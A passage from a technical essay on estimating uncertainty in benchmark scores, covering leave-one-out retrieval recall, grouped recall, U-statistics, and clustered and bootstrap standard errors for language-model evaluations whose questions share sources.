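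SE = (standard deviation of r_c − d_c over the classes) / √C.

A common shortcut is to group the stored results by class and compute a clustered standard error. When the classes are equal in size, this is the standard deviation of r_c alone, divided by √C. It accounts for correlation within a class but leaves out d_c, because the stored results don't show which class caused a failure or whether the query would have succeeded without that class.

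If half of 100 species are distinctive, with a recall of 90%, and half are easily confused with other species, with a recall of 50%, the overall score is 70%. The standard deviation of r_c is 20 points, so the clustered standard error is 2.0 points. Suppose also that deleting a confusable species would rescue a number of other species' queries equal to 20% of its own image count, while deleting a distinctive species would rescue none. Then r_c − d_c is 90% for distinctive species and 30% for confusable ones, and the standard error is 3.0 points. The naive formula would give 0.6 points with the 5,924 images of CUB-200-2011.

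The clustered figure can also be too large. If the species with high recall were the ones that attracted other species' queries, r_c − d_c would be 70% and 50%, and the standard error would be 1.0 point. Similar-looking species tend to lower one another's recall, so the first pattern seems more likely in practice, but an evaluator can check by computing d_c.

The calculation needs more than K neighbours per query, because one class may fill all of the first K places. K + m neighbours are always enough. When class sizes are unequal, the program computes each deleted score directly instead of using the formula with r_c and d_c.

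If the classes are independent draws, Efron and Stein's result applies and the estimate is again biased upwards. Interactions between classes could make the bias large when most classes compete with one another. The estimate is also noisy when there are few sampling units. If the adjusted values are close to normal, the relative error of the standard error is about 1/√(2(C − 1)), or 7% for 100 species. For *VisDrone-ReID*, a claim about new footage would require deleting one of the 17 drone videos at a time, and the relative error would be 18%.

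### What cross-validation theory allows

Results about the variance of cross-validation also apply to leave-one-out Recall@1. In k-fold cross-validation, the data are split into k parts, or folds, and the rule tested on each fold is fitted to the others. Leave-one-out is the case k = n.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every data distribution. For leave-one-out scores, suppose μ is the mean result and γ is the covariance of two results, which by symmetry is the same for every pair. The earlier formula for correlated results then becomes Var(x̄) = s²/n + (n − 1)γ/n. The square of a single result has expected value s² + μ², and the product of two different results has expected value γ + μ². Combining them with weights 1/n and (n − 1)/n gives Var(x̄) + μ², but the evaluator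 can't subtract μ² without knowing the true mean. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether a high score reflects a high mean or a positive shared error. A second, independent test set would solve the problem, because the product of two independent scores has expected value μ².

It is still possible to use estimates that err in a known direction, like the jackknife, or estimates that become accurate in large samples under extra conditions. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) gives an estimate of the second kind. The target of its confidence intervals is the average error, on new data, of the rules fitted during cross-validation. In leave-one-out retrieval, each rule is a gallery with one item missing, so the target is practically the success rate of new queries against the same gallery.

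By their central limit theorem, the difference between the cross-validation score and this target is approximately normal for independent data, with variance σ²/n. Here σ² is the variance of h̄(z), the average result of item z over all the galleries it might have been tested with. This variance therefore measures only how much items differ in difficulty.

The theorem requires algorithmic stability, meaning that a quantity Bayle and colleagues call the loss stability must shrink faster than σ²/n, or faster than 1/n if σ² doesn't approach zero. Replacing one training item changes the result on a new item. The loss stability is the average, over all draws, of the squared difference between this change and its average over all new items.

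Under this condition and a milder one, they show that the variance of the stored results is a consistent estimate of σ². When each result in leave-one-out evaluation is 0 or 1, that estimate is x̄(1 − x̄), so the interval is exactly the naive interval and, according to the theorem, the dependence does not affect its width.

In their experiments with ten folds on particle-physics and flight-delay data, these intervals had coverage near 95% with 700 or more data points and were narrower than the alternatives. For ridge regression, the narrowest interval based on a distribution-free inequality was 91 times as wide as the widest of these intervals. But when they compared pairs of less stable models, their test found differences too often, and the variance of the standardised score was much larger than the theorem's value of 1.

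### Does retrieval meet the stability condition?

By the same argument as in the mean-square bound, replacing one of the n − 1 gallery items changes a new query's Recall@K result with probability at most 2K/(n − 1). Each result is 0 or 1, so any change has size 1, and the mean squared change equals the probability of a change, which is of order K/n. With K fixed, this shrinks at the rate 1/n, but the theorem requires a faster rate.

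The upper bound alone doesn't prove that the condition fails, because some replacements don't change the result. On the line with 90% majorities and K = 1, a change of nearest neighbour alters the result 18% of the time, so the loss stability is about 2 × 0.18/n = 0.36/n. Subtracting the average change matters only at order 1/n². Here σ² is 0.058, so the loss stability stays at about six times σ²/n instead of becoming negligible.

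The failure affects the interval as well as the proof. The table gives the variances for this example, with standard errors for 10,000 items.

| Quantity | n × variance | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| σ² in the theorem | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| Naive estimate | 0.148 | 0.38 |
| True value, new queries against the same gallery | 0.198 | 0.44 |
| True value, new test sets | 0.313 | 0.56 |
| Jackknife estimate | 0.493 | 0.70 |

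Nominal 95% naive intervals cover the success rate of new queries about 91% of the time. If the theorem applied, it would justify the naive intervals for this target, and the first three rows would agree.

The stability that Devroye and Wagner use for k-nearest-neighbour methods is of order K/n, which is enough for their mean-square bound but not for the theorem of Bayle and colleagues. Bayle and colleagues cite this work when they remark that their stability assumptions cover these methods, including the one-nearest-neighbour rule. The remark is right for some rules in which the number of neighbours grows. If a regression rule averages the values of K neighbours, replacing one training point changes the prediction by about 1/K, with probability of order K/n. The mean squared change is then of order 1/(Kn), which shrinks faster than 1/n as K grows. Recall@K doesn't average its neighbours,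 so a larger K doesn't make it more stable in this way.

The condition could still hold for a retrieval benchmark if almost every query's result depended only on the query. Some products might be so distinctive that their queries succeed in any gallery, and others so generic that their queries always fail. Replacing another item would then rarely change a query's result, and the naive interval would be close to correct for new queries against the same gallery.

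*Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2024) proves that leave-one-out intervals with the naive standard error are valid for a wide range of models, including some nearest-neighbour rules. However, its assumptions also exclude Recall@K. The error measure must vary smoothly with the prediction, but a retrieval result jumps between 0 and 1. The root-mean-square change from removing one item must also shrink faster than 1/√n, which it generally does not when the number of neighbours is fixed.

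Even a stable method may need a different variance for the expected score over new test sets. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) distinguishes central limit theorems centred on the random error of the fitted rules from those centred on a fixed expected error, and identifies a condition under which the two are equivalent. On the line they aren't equivalent, because the success rate of new queries varies from one gallery to the next. Bayle and colleagues leave intervals for the expected error to future work, which they say is most needed on variance estimation.

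## Does splitting the classes into separate groups solve the problem?

Instead of estimating the variance of a dependent score, an evaluator can change the score so that it averages independent terms. Zhdanov and Karpukhin do this with Grouped Recall@K. They divide the classes into non-overlapping groups of S classes, run leave-one-out retrieval inside each group, and average the group scores. If there are g groups with scores R₁, …, R_g, then

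Grouped Recall@K = (1/g) Σ Rᵢ, with standard error s_R/√g,

where s_R is the standard deviation of the group scores. A query never searches outside its own group, so no neighbour relation links two groups. Results inside a group still depend on one another, but that dependence shows up in how much the group scores vary, so the standard error includes it. The search is also cheaper, because each query is compared with fewer images.

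Their stated reason for the new metric was that the central limit theorem does not apply to dependent results. This was wrong, but a standard error this simple would still be useful. They also wanted a new metric because ordinary Recall@K falls as a test set gains classes.

### Why recall falls as classes are added

Adding a class to a gallery can push a query's correct matches down the ranking but never up. The size of the effect at K = 1 follows from a result in Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*. For a given query, let u be the probability that its nearest correct match is closer than every image of one randomly drawn wrong class. With k classes there are k − 1 wrong ones. If they are independent draws, the query beats all of them with probability u^(k−1), so

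expected Recall@1 = E[u^(k−1)].

If u is 0.99 for every query, expected recall is 91.4% with 10 classes and 37.0% with 100. If u is 0.99 for half the queries and 1 for the rest, the figures are 95.7% and 68.5%.

Zheng and colleagues require that a class's score for a query not depend on the other classes, and they list k-nearest-neighbour classifiers among the methods that don't meet this requirement. But Recall@1 with a fixed embedding model does meet it, because each class's score is the distance from the query to the nearest image of that class.

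Face recognition shows the same decline. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites measurements on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, where the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the gallery size. Error rates for deciding whether two samples come from the same person behave differently, because no third person is involved. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found no systematic change in these rates in simulations with the same range of gallery sizes.

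The decline matters when comparing recall on two sets with different numbers of classes, such as a large training set and a small test set, but it can't explain every gap. *The Group Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2019) reports a Recall@1 of about 93% on the training half of Cars-196 and 7.5 points less on the test half, even though both halves have 98 classes.

An alternative to grouping is to report the score that random guessing would achieve. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) calculates this baseline for K = 1 by dividing each query's number of correct matches by its gallery size and averaging over the queries. With 59 images per species, the baseline is 1.0% for 100 species and 9.8% for ten. It helps readers interpret a low score, but it doesn't make the scores for 100 and ten species comparable. In the example with u = 0.99, recall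 differs by 54 points between the two, while the baseline differs by only 9.

A better method is to average the larger set's recall over random subsets with as many classes as the smaller set. This gives both sets the same number of classes without reducing them to groups of ten.

### The experiments

Zhdanov and Karpukhin checked their intervals by splitting the test classes of four benchmarks into two subsets and comparing the grouped scores. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

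| Test set | Recall@1 | Grouped Recall@1 | Bound | Difference between subsets | Bound on difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars-196 | 8.4 | 32.1 | 33.4 | 1.8 ± 0.8 | 2.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 6.8 | 29.8 | 32.5 | 2.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 |
| In-Shop | 23.4 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Stanford Online Products | 21.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every average difference is within its bound, but that would also be true if the bounds were far too wide. If we assume that the bounds are 95% limits for a normally distributed difference, the average absolute difference should be about 41% of the bound, although the paper doesn't state the confidence level. The reported averages are 64%, 33%, 38% and 22%. These are roughly the right size, but they suggest that the interval may be too narrow for cars and too wide for products. Counting how often the difference exceeds the bound over many splits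 would test coverage directly.

The ordinary recall figures are oddly low. The table lists 8.4% for Cars-196, while *The Group Loss for Deep Metric Learning* reached about 85% on the same test set. So it's unclear how well the intervals would work for strong models, whose group scores would be bunched close to 100%.

In another experiment, Zhdanov and Karpukhin aimed to show that the grouped metric can measure overfitting, the gap between performance on training and test data. They trained a network on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with increasing amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. They used groups of ten classes.

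| Dropout | Grouped, training | Grouped, test | Grouped gap | Ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 69.6 | 66.0 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.99 | 44.2 | 48.0 | −3.8 | 0.9 |

The grouped gap grows up to a dropout of 0.7 and then turns negative at 0.99, where the network performs much worse on both sets. The ordinary gap ends closer to zero. These results don't support their claim that the grouped gap, unlike the ordinary one, slowly approaches zero. CIFAR100's training and test sets also have the same 100 classes, so the experiment doesn't test the metric's main advantage, comparing sets with different numbers of classes.

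In a comparison of model sizes, even a large network had negative grouped gaps on Cars-196, In-Shop and Stanford Online Products. Zhdanov and Karpukhin conclude that these models overfit little. That may be right, but the gap can also be negative because the test classes happen to be easier than the training classes.

### When are the groups independent?

The groups' scores are independent if the classes are independent draws from one population, the embedding model was fixed before anyone used the test classes, and the grouping ignores the images and the results. Each group is then an independent draw of S classes, and its score depends only on that draw.

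Zheng and colleagues also assume that classes are independent, but they call this an approximation because people often choose the classes at least partly by hand. Classes can also share a source, as when a *VisDrone-ReID* video contains both people and vehicles. Random grouping would spread the objects from one dark or blurry video across many groups, so the scores of those groups would be correlated. To keep the groups independent, all objects from a video would have to be in the same group.

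The condition on the model fails if a team trains several versions and keeps the one with the best test score. That choice depends on all the groups at once. The winning score is too high on average, and grouping doesn't correct this.

The condition on the grouping is easy to break by accident. Suppose a file lists related bird species next to one another and the evaluator takes the classes in file order, ten at a time. One group might then be mostly gulls and another mostly woodpeckers. These groups are harder than random ones, so the average no longer estimates recall against ten randomly drawn species. Shuffling the classes first avoids the problem.

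### What grouping costs

Grouped Recall@K estimates the expected recall against S classes instead of all the classes in the benchmark. In the first table, the grouped score is more than three times the ordinary score on every dataset. The two measures can also rank models differently. Suppose model A has u = 0.99 for every query, while model B has u = 1 for 70% of queries and 0.5 for the rest. A scores 91.4% and B 70.1% in groups of ten, but against 100 classes A scores 37.0% and B 70.0%. Zhdanov and Karpukhin found that the grouped and ordinary scores of their models were highly correlated, so reversals this extreme may be rare.

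Estimating the full benchmark score from small groups requires extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues tested a method for this in simulations with normally distributed data. Its largest root-mean-square error across noise levels was 0.9 points when extrapolating from 5,000 classes to 10,000, and 9.8 points when extrapolating from 500 to 10,000.

The other drawback is that there are few groups. The 100 test species of CUB-200-2011 make only ten groups of ten. With so few scores, the estimated standard deviation s_R is uncertain, so the interval should use Student's t distribution. This accounts for the uncertainty if the group scores are close to normal. For ten groups, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96. An interval with 1.96 would have about 92% coverage. Larger groups bring the target closer to the full benchmark but leave fewer scores, as the table shows for 100 classes.

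| Classes per group | Groups | Multiplier for 95% | Expected Recall@1 if u = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2.09 | 96.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.26 | 91.4% |
| 25 | 4 | 3.18 | 78.6% |
| 50 | 2 | 12.71 | 61.1% |

Stanford Online Products doesn't have this problem, since its 11,316 classes make 1,131 groups of ten with six classes left over.

Reshuffling the classes produces more groups, but their scores are not independent if the groups overlap. In research on few-shot learning, where a model must learn classes from a handful of examples, evaluators build many small tasks from one dataset, and the tasks usually overlap. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares intervals from 600 overlapping tasks with intervals from tasks that share no images. On a set of 1,500 aircraft photographs, one method's interval was ±0.85 points with overlapping tasks and ±5.59 with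 separate ones. Each task uses 100 images, so there can be at most 15 separate tasks. The narrow interval covers only the variation from drawing new random tasks from the same photographs, so drawing more tasks can make it arbitrarily narrow.

Lafargue and colleagues could narrow the valid intervals by using fewer queries per task, which leaves images for more tasks. With five labelled examples per class, about five queries per class worked best, compared with the usual 15. Changing the number of queries doesn't affect the expected accuracy, whereas changing S to get more groups in Grouped Recall@K changes the quantity being estimated.

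### Averaging over all groupings

Two evaluators who shuffle the same classes differently will report different grouped scores for the same model. For example, queries for two similar gull classes may fail when both classes are in the same group but succeed when they are separated. The standard error s_R/√g includes this noise from the shuffle, so the interval is valid but wider than necessary.

Averaging over every possible grouping removes the noise from the choice of grouping. Each set of S classes occurs in equally many groupings, so this is the same as averaging the scores of all possible sets of S classes. Such an average is called a U-statistic, which averages a function, called the kernel, over all subsets of size S in a sample of independent draws. The kernel doesn't depend on the order of the draws. Here each draw is a class with all its images, and the kernel is the leave-one-out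 recall of a group. The expected value is the same as for a single grouping, so the target is still recall against S classes.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten classes from 100, but Recall@1 doesn't require scoring them one by one. Zheng and colleagues give a shortcut based on ranks, which carries over to retrieval. For each query, count the wrong classes that have at least one image closer than the nearest correct match, and call this number w. The query succeeds in a group exactly when none of these w classes is in it. Among all groups of S that contain the query's own class, out of C classes in total, the share in which it succeeds is

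(C − 1 − w choose S − 1) / (C − 1 choose S − 1).

If the classes are equal in size, the average of these shares over all queries is the U-statistic. With C = 100 and S = 10, a query counts as 1 if w = 0, 0.91 if w = 1, and 0.61 if w = 5. In a single grouping, each query would count as 0 or 1. For larger K, an evaluator can approximate the average with a few hundred random groupings.

Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, derived the variance of a U-statistic. Let vⱼ be the covariance between the scores of two groups that have exactly j classes in common. Then

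Var(U) = Σ pⱼvⱼ, with pⱼ = (S choose j)(C − S choose S − j) / (C choose S),

where j runs from 1 to S. The weight pⱼ is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share j classes. For groups of ten from 100 classes, it is 41% for one shared class and 20% for two. Another 33% of pairs share none and contribute nothing.

When C is much larger than S, almost all overlapping groups share just one class, and the variance is close to S²v₁/C. By Hoeffding's central limit theorem, √C(U − θ) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance S²v₁ as C grows, where θ is the target. The theorem requires the classes to be independent draws from one distribution and the kernel to have finite variance, which is always true of recall. It also requires S to stay fixed as C grows, so it doesn't cover ordinary leave-one-out recall, where S = C.

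*U-Statistics* (Ferguson, 2005) also covers the exception v₁ = 0, where the limit has no spread at this scale and the finer fluctuations aren't normal. For retrieval, this would mean that no class on its own changes the expected score of the groups it joins. That is unlikely, because some species are easier to match than others.

How much averaging helps depends on where the variance comes from. Suppose the group scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, with half of the variance coming from how hard single species are and half from pairs, such as two gulls that the model confuses only when both are present. With 100 species split once into ten groups, the standard error is 5/√10 = 1.6 points. Averaging over all groupings leaves the single-species part of the variance unchanged but divides the pair part by 11, so the standard error falls to 1.2 points.

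The formula s_R/√g no longer applies because the groups overlap. The delete-one-class jackknife still applies, and its bias is less of a problem than it was for ordinary leave-one-out recall. It counts pair effects twice, but these now shrink faster than the rest of the variance as the number of classes grows, so the relative bias approaches zero. In the example with 100 species, the standard error would be about 4% too large.

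### A fixed split into queries and gallery

Splitting the photographs into queries and a gallery, as described earlier, is a simpler way to get results that are independent given the gallery. It divides the photographs of each species rather than the species themselves, so every species remains in the search and the standard error can be computed without groups.

Splitting the CUB-200-2011 photographs equally between queries and gallery halves the number of queries, which raises the naive standard error at a score of 70% from 0.60 to 0.84 points. Using more of the photographs as queries reduces the standard error but makes the task harder. With nine gallery photographs and about 50 queries per species, the standard error would be 0.65 points, but each query would have nine correct matches to find instead of 58. For Stanford Online Products, with about five photographs per product, even an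 equal split leaves only two or three correct matches. Swapping the two halves and averaging both scores would use every photograph as a query, but the two scores would depend on the same photographs, so their results would no longer be independent.

The split also supports a narrower conclusion than grouping does, because its interval applies only to new photographs of the same species, searched against the same gallery. A claim about new species would still require treating whole classes as the sampling units.

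## What happens when questions share a source?

In question answering, dependence comes from how the questions were collected, not from the scoring. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual benchmarks translate one question into many languages. Other benchmarks fill one template with different names and numbers, or take many coding tasks from one software repository. An evaluator may also ask the same question several times. If the sources are independent draws, results from different sources are independent, and the evaluator only needs to estimate the covariances within each source.

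### The clustered standard error

Miller does this with a formula from the social sciences. Let x_{i,c} be the result on question i in cluster c, and x̄ the mean of all n results. Then

SE_clustered = √( SE_naive² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (x_{i,c} − x̄)(x_{j,c} − x̄) ).

The triple sum runs over the clusters and, within each cluster, over every ordered pair of different questions. Each product of deviations estimates one of the covariances that the naive formula leaves out. For results of 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to

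SE_clustered = (1/n) √(Σ D_c²),

where D_c is the sum of the deviations in cluster c.

Suppose a benchmark has four passages with three questions each, and a model answers 8 of the 12 questions correctly. The mean score is 2/3, so each correct answer deviates from the mean by 1/3 and each wrong answer by −2/3.

| Passage | Results | D_c | D_c² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
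| C | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 6, so the clustered standard error is √6/12 = 0.204. The naive one is √(0.667 × 0.333/12) = 0.136. Most of the difference comes from passage D, where the model failed every question.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The last column of the table gives the intraclass correlation that would produce the ratio if all clusters were the same size.

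| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions would. RACE-H loses little precision because it has only about three questions per passage and their results are weakly correlated. Miller concludes from these results that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow.

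The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single results, is an alternative to Miller's formula. It can draw the same cluster more than once, but this causes no trouble here, because a copied question can't change another question's result as a copied image can in retrieval. When clusters are equal in size, the variance of the resampled averages matches the formula, apart from simulation noise. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for the cluster bootstrap. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) resamples whole scientific papers to get intervals for AI reviewers. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) resamples whole questions, because each one appears under many user profiles and the intraclass correlation is 0.45.

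A third option is a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own random shift in average score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this model assumes the same correlation within every cluster. If some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, its results can differ from those of Miller's formula, which doesn't make that assumption. A difference between the two is therefore a useful warning that the correlation may vary across clusters.

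### Repeated answers to one question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Miller splits the variance of a result into Var(x), the variance of the success rate from question to question, and σ², the average variance of repeated answers to one question. If the model answers each of n independent questions K times, the score has variance

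(Var(x) + σ²/K)/n.

More answers per question reduce only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and σ² = 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two thirds.

A common mistake is to pool all the answers and treat them as Kn independent results. In this example, with 100 questions and ten answers each, pooling gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct standard error is 3.2 points for estimating performance on new questions, and 1.3 points for the model's average success rate on these 100 questions, where the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers.

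For an interval that should generalize to new questions, the remedy is to average the scores of the answers to each question and compute the standard error from the n averages. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* notes that the evaluation framework Inspect does this when the user sets its "epochs" parameter. If the questions also share passages, the clustered formula is applied to the averages.

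The loss of information can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carry as much information as 407 independent ones.

Miller also considers ways to remove the answer noise. In a multiple-choice test without written reasoning, an evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the result, which makes σ² zero. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is less useful. In a true/false version of the example above, a temperature of zero turns every success rate above one half into 1 and every other rate into 0. This removes the answer noise but raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the original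 temperature. It can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

Whether a score counts prompts or answers also affects what it means. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2 counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. The share of prompts with a harmful case is therefore 1.2%. Users receive single answers, though, and the share of answers that were harmful can't be calculated from the published count.

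### Templates, rules and repositories

Miller's ratios come from finished benchmarks, whereas Qiu varied the number of sources while keeping the number of problems fixed. The GSM-Symbolic experiment from the opening section used 250 templates derived from 100 grade-school questions, with 20 variants of each template. A small model answered each problem 64 times. Each simulated evaluation then drew 100 problems, always in the same mix of three difficulty levels, and 16 of the 64 answers to each problem.

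| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation, points | Coverage of naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

Adding more problems per template barely improves the precision of the score if the number of templates stays the same. At the estimated intraclass correlation of 0.74, going from five to ten problems on each of 20 templates doubles the size of the evaluation but lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. A team that is limited to 100 problems and wants a standard deviation below 4 points needs about 50 templates.

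Coding tasks from the same repository have much less in common. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories. For the median system, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in results. Even so, scores on 20 tasks from each of two repositories had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random, which made them about as precise as scores on 26 random tasks.

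A small correlation also matters when clusters are large. The full benchmark has about 42 tasks per repository, so a correlation of 0.034 gives a design effect of 2.4. For a claim about new repositories, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of at least 1.5 (more if we allow for the repositories' unequal sizes).

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a far stronger effect in *DiagnosticIQ*. Their benchmark's questions are about which repair fits a fault in equipment such as chillers and boilers, and 5,180 of them come from 118 rules written by engineers. They give an average intraclass correlation of 0.896 within rules, a design effect of about 40, and an effective sample of about 130 questions.

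The correlation of 0.896 is hard to reconcile with their other results. For a model that is right 75% of the time, accuracy would need a standard deviation of about 41 points across rules, with nearly every rule at 0% or 100%. De Silva and colleagues measured an average of 22 points, and found only 7.3% of the accuracies at exactly 0% or 100%. A spread of 22 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 to 0.25, a design effect of about 10 and roughly 500 effective questions, which is a tenth of the actual number but still more than a correlation of 0.896 would give. Their confidence intervals also fit this smaller design effect. When they treated each rule's average as one observation, the half-width grew from 1.3 to 4.1 points, a factor of 3.2, and 3.2² is about 10. The reported 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average over its 44 questions, which would be about 0.92 if the correlation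 between single questions were 0.2.

### Drawing from a finite pool

Qiu also tested whether the design effect can predict the spread of scores before anyone runs the evaluation. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from 15 original questions and measured the spread on the other 85. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated it from ten systems and tested the prediction on the other 119. The table shows the standard deviation as a multiple of its value in the least concentrated draw of the same size, which is one problem per template for GSM-Symbolic and 40 random tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

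| Benchmark | Sources × problems | Design effect alone | With finite-pool correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
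| SWE-bench Verified | 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

The correction is necessary because Qiu's target is the score over the whole pool of available problems. If an evaluation draws R of the T sources in the pool without replacement, the variance due to the choice of sources is multiplied by 1 − R/T, which is zero when every source is drawn. On GSM-Symbolic, the correction mainly affects the draws with one problem per template, because they use much of the template pool (30 of the 40 templates at the hardest level). Their standard deviation is smaller than the textbook formula implies, so the ratios are larger. On SWE-bench Verified, only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so drawing eight of them almost fixes the mix of repositories, and the score varies slightly less than with random tasks. Drawing every repository with equal probability also biased the score, putting its average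 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks.

The factor 1 − R/T doesn't apply to claims about templates or repositories outside the pool, which require the larger, uncorrected variance.

### When there are few clusters

Miller's formula and the cluster bootstrap both give standard errors that are too small when there are few clusters. Both measure deviations from the observed mean, which is computed from the same clusters. With only one cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero even if the score would change a lot with another source. With C clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (C − 1)/C of the true variance. The estimate is also noisy, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier from Student's t distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 1.96.

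The table shows the combined effect, assuming the cluster averages are normally distributed. The last column gives the coverage Qiu measured on SWE-bench Verified for a bootstrap that resamples whole repositories.

| Clusters | Shortfall in standard error | Correct multiplier | Expected coverage without corrections | Measured by Qiu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 12.71 | 60% | 53% |
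| 4 | 13% | 3.18 | 81% | 82% |
| 8 | 6% | 2.36 | 89% | 91% |
| 20 | 3% | 2.09 | 93% | |
| 50 | 1% | 2.01 | 94% | |

The two coverage columns are close, though they needn't agree exactly because Qiu's target is the score on the benchmark's own 500 tasks. On GSM-Symbolic, a bootstrap of ten templates covered 85% of the time. That is below the 90% expected for ten clusters, probably because the templates were split among three difficulty levels, with three or four in each. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters, citing the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller.

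The simplest correction is to multiply the variance by C/(C − 1) and use the t multiplier. The delete-one-cluster jackknife already includes the C/(C − 1) factor. It isn't biased upward here as it was in retrieval, because removing one passage doesn't change the results on the others. Qiu names two more elaborate methods. The CR2 estimator rescales the deviations in each cluster, which helps when clusters differ in size. The wild cluster bootstrap creates new datasets by multiplying all the deviations in a cluster by the same randomly chosen factor, often +1 or −1.

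All of these methods estimate the variance between sources from the clusters in the sample. With two clusters, the correct multiplier is so large that the interval is almost uninformative, and with one cluster, the variance can't be estimated. The estimate then has to come from other data. Qiu's widened intervals, described in the opening section, take the intraclass correlation from a pilot study. On SWE-bench Verified, they contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

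The pilot must include enough sources. With six original questions, the error in the predicted ratio for ten templates ranged from −38% to +20% in most trials. With 15 to 24 questions, the errors stayed between −12% and +16%. Qiu's pilot of 15 questions needed 2,560 answers, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it is only worthwhile if a team reuses the estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, the pilot needed no new answers because the results of earlier systems are public, and using three systems worked nearly as well as using ten. But the intraclass correlation differs between models, so a team should recalculate it once it has its own results. With two repositories of 20 tasks each, for example, the middle half of the systems had measured ratios between 1.13 and 1.37.

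The pilot also must not share sources with the evaluation. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates at random within each difficulty level, but most of the original questions in the pilot also had templates in the test data. Removing this overlap didn't change the results for average accuracy, but with ten templates it reduced coverage for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct, from 80% to 76%. The method therefore isn't reliable for pass@16, even when the pilot and test data share no original questions.

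### Small test sets

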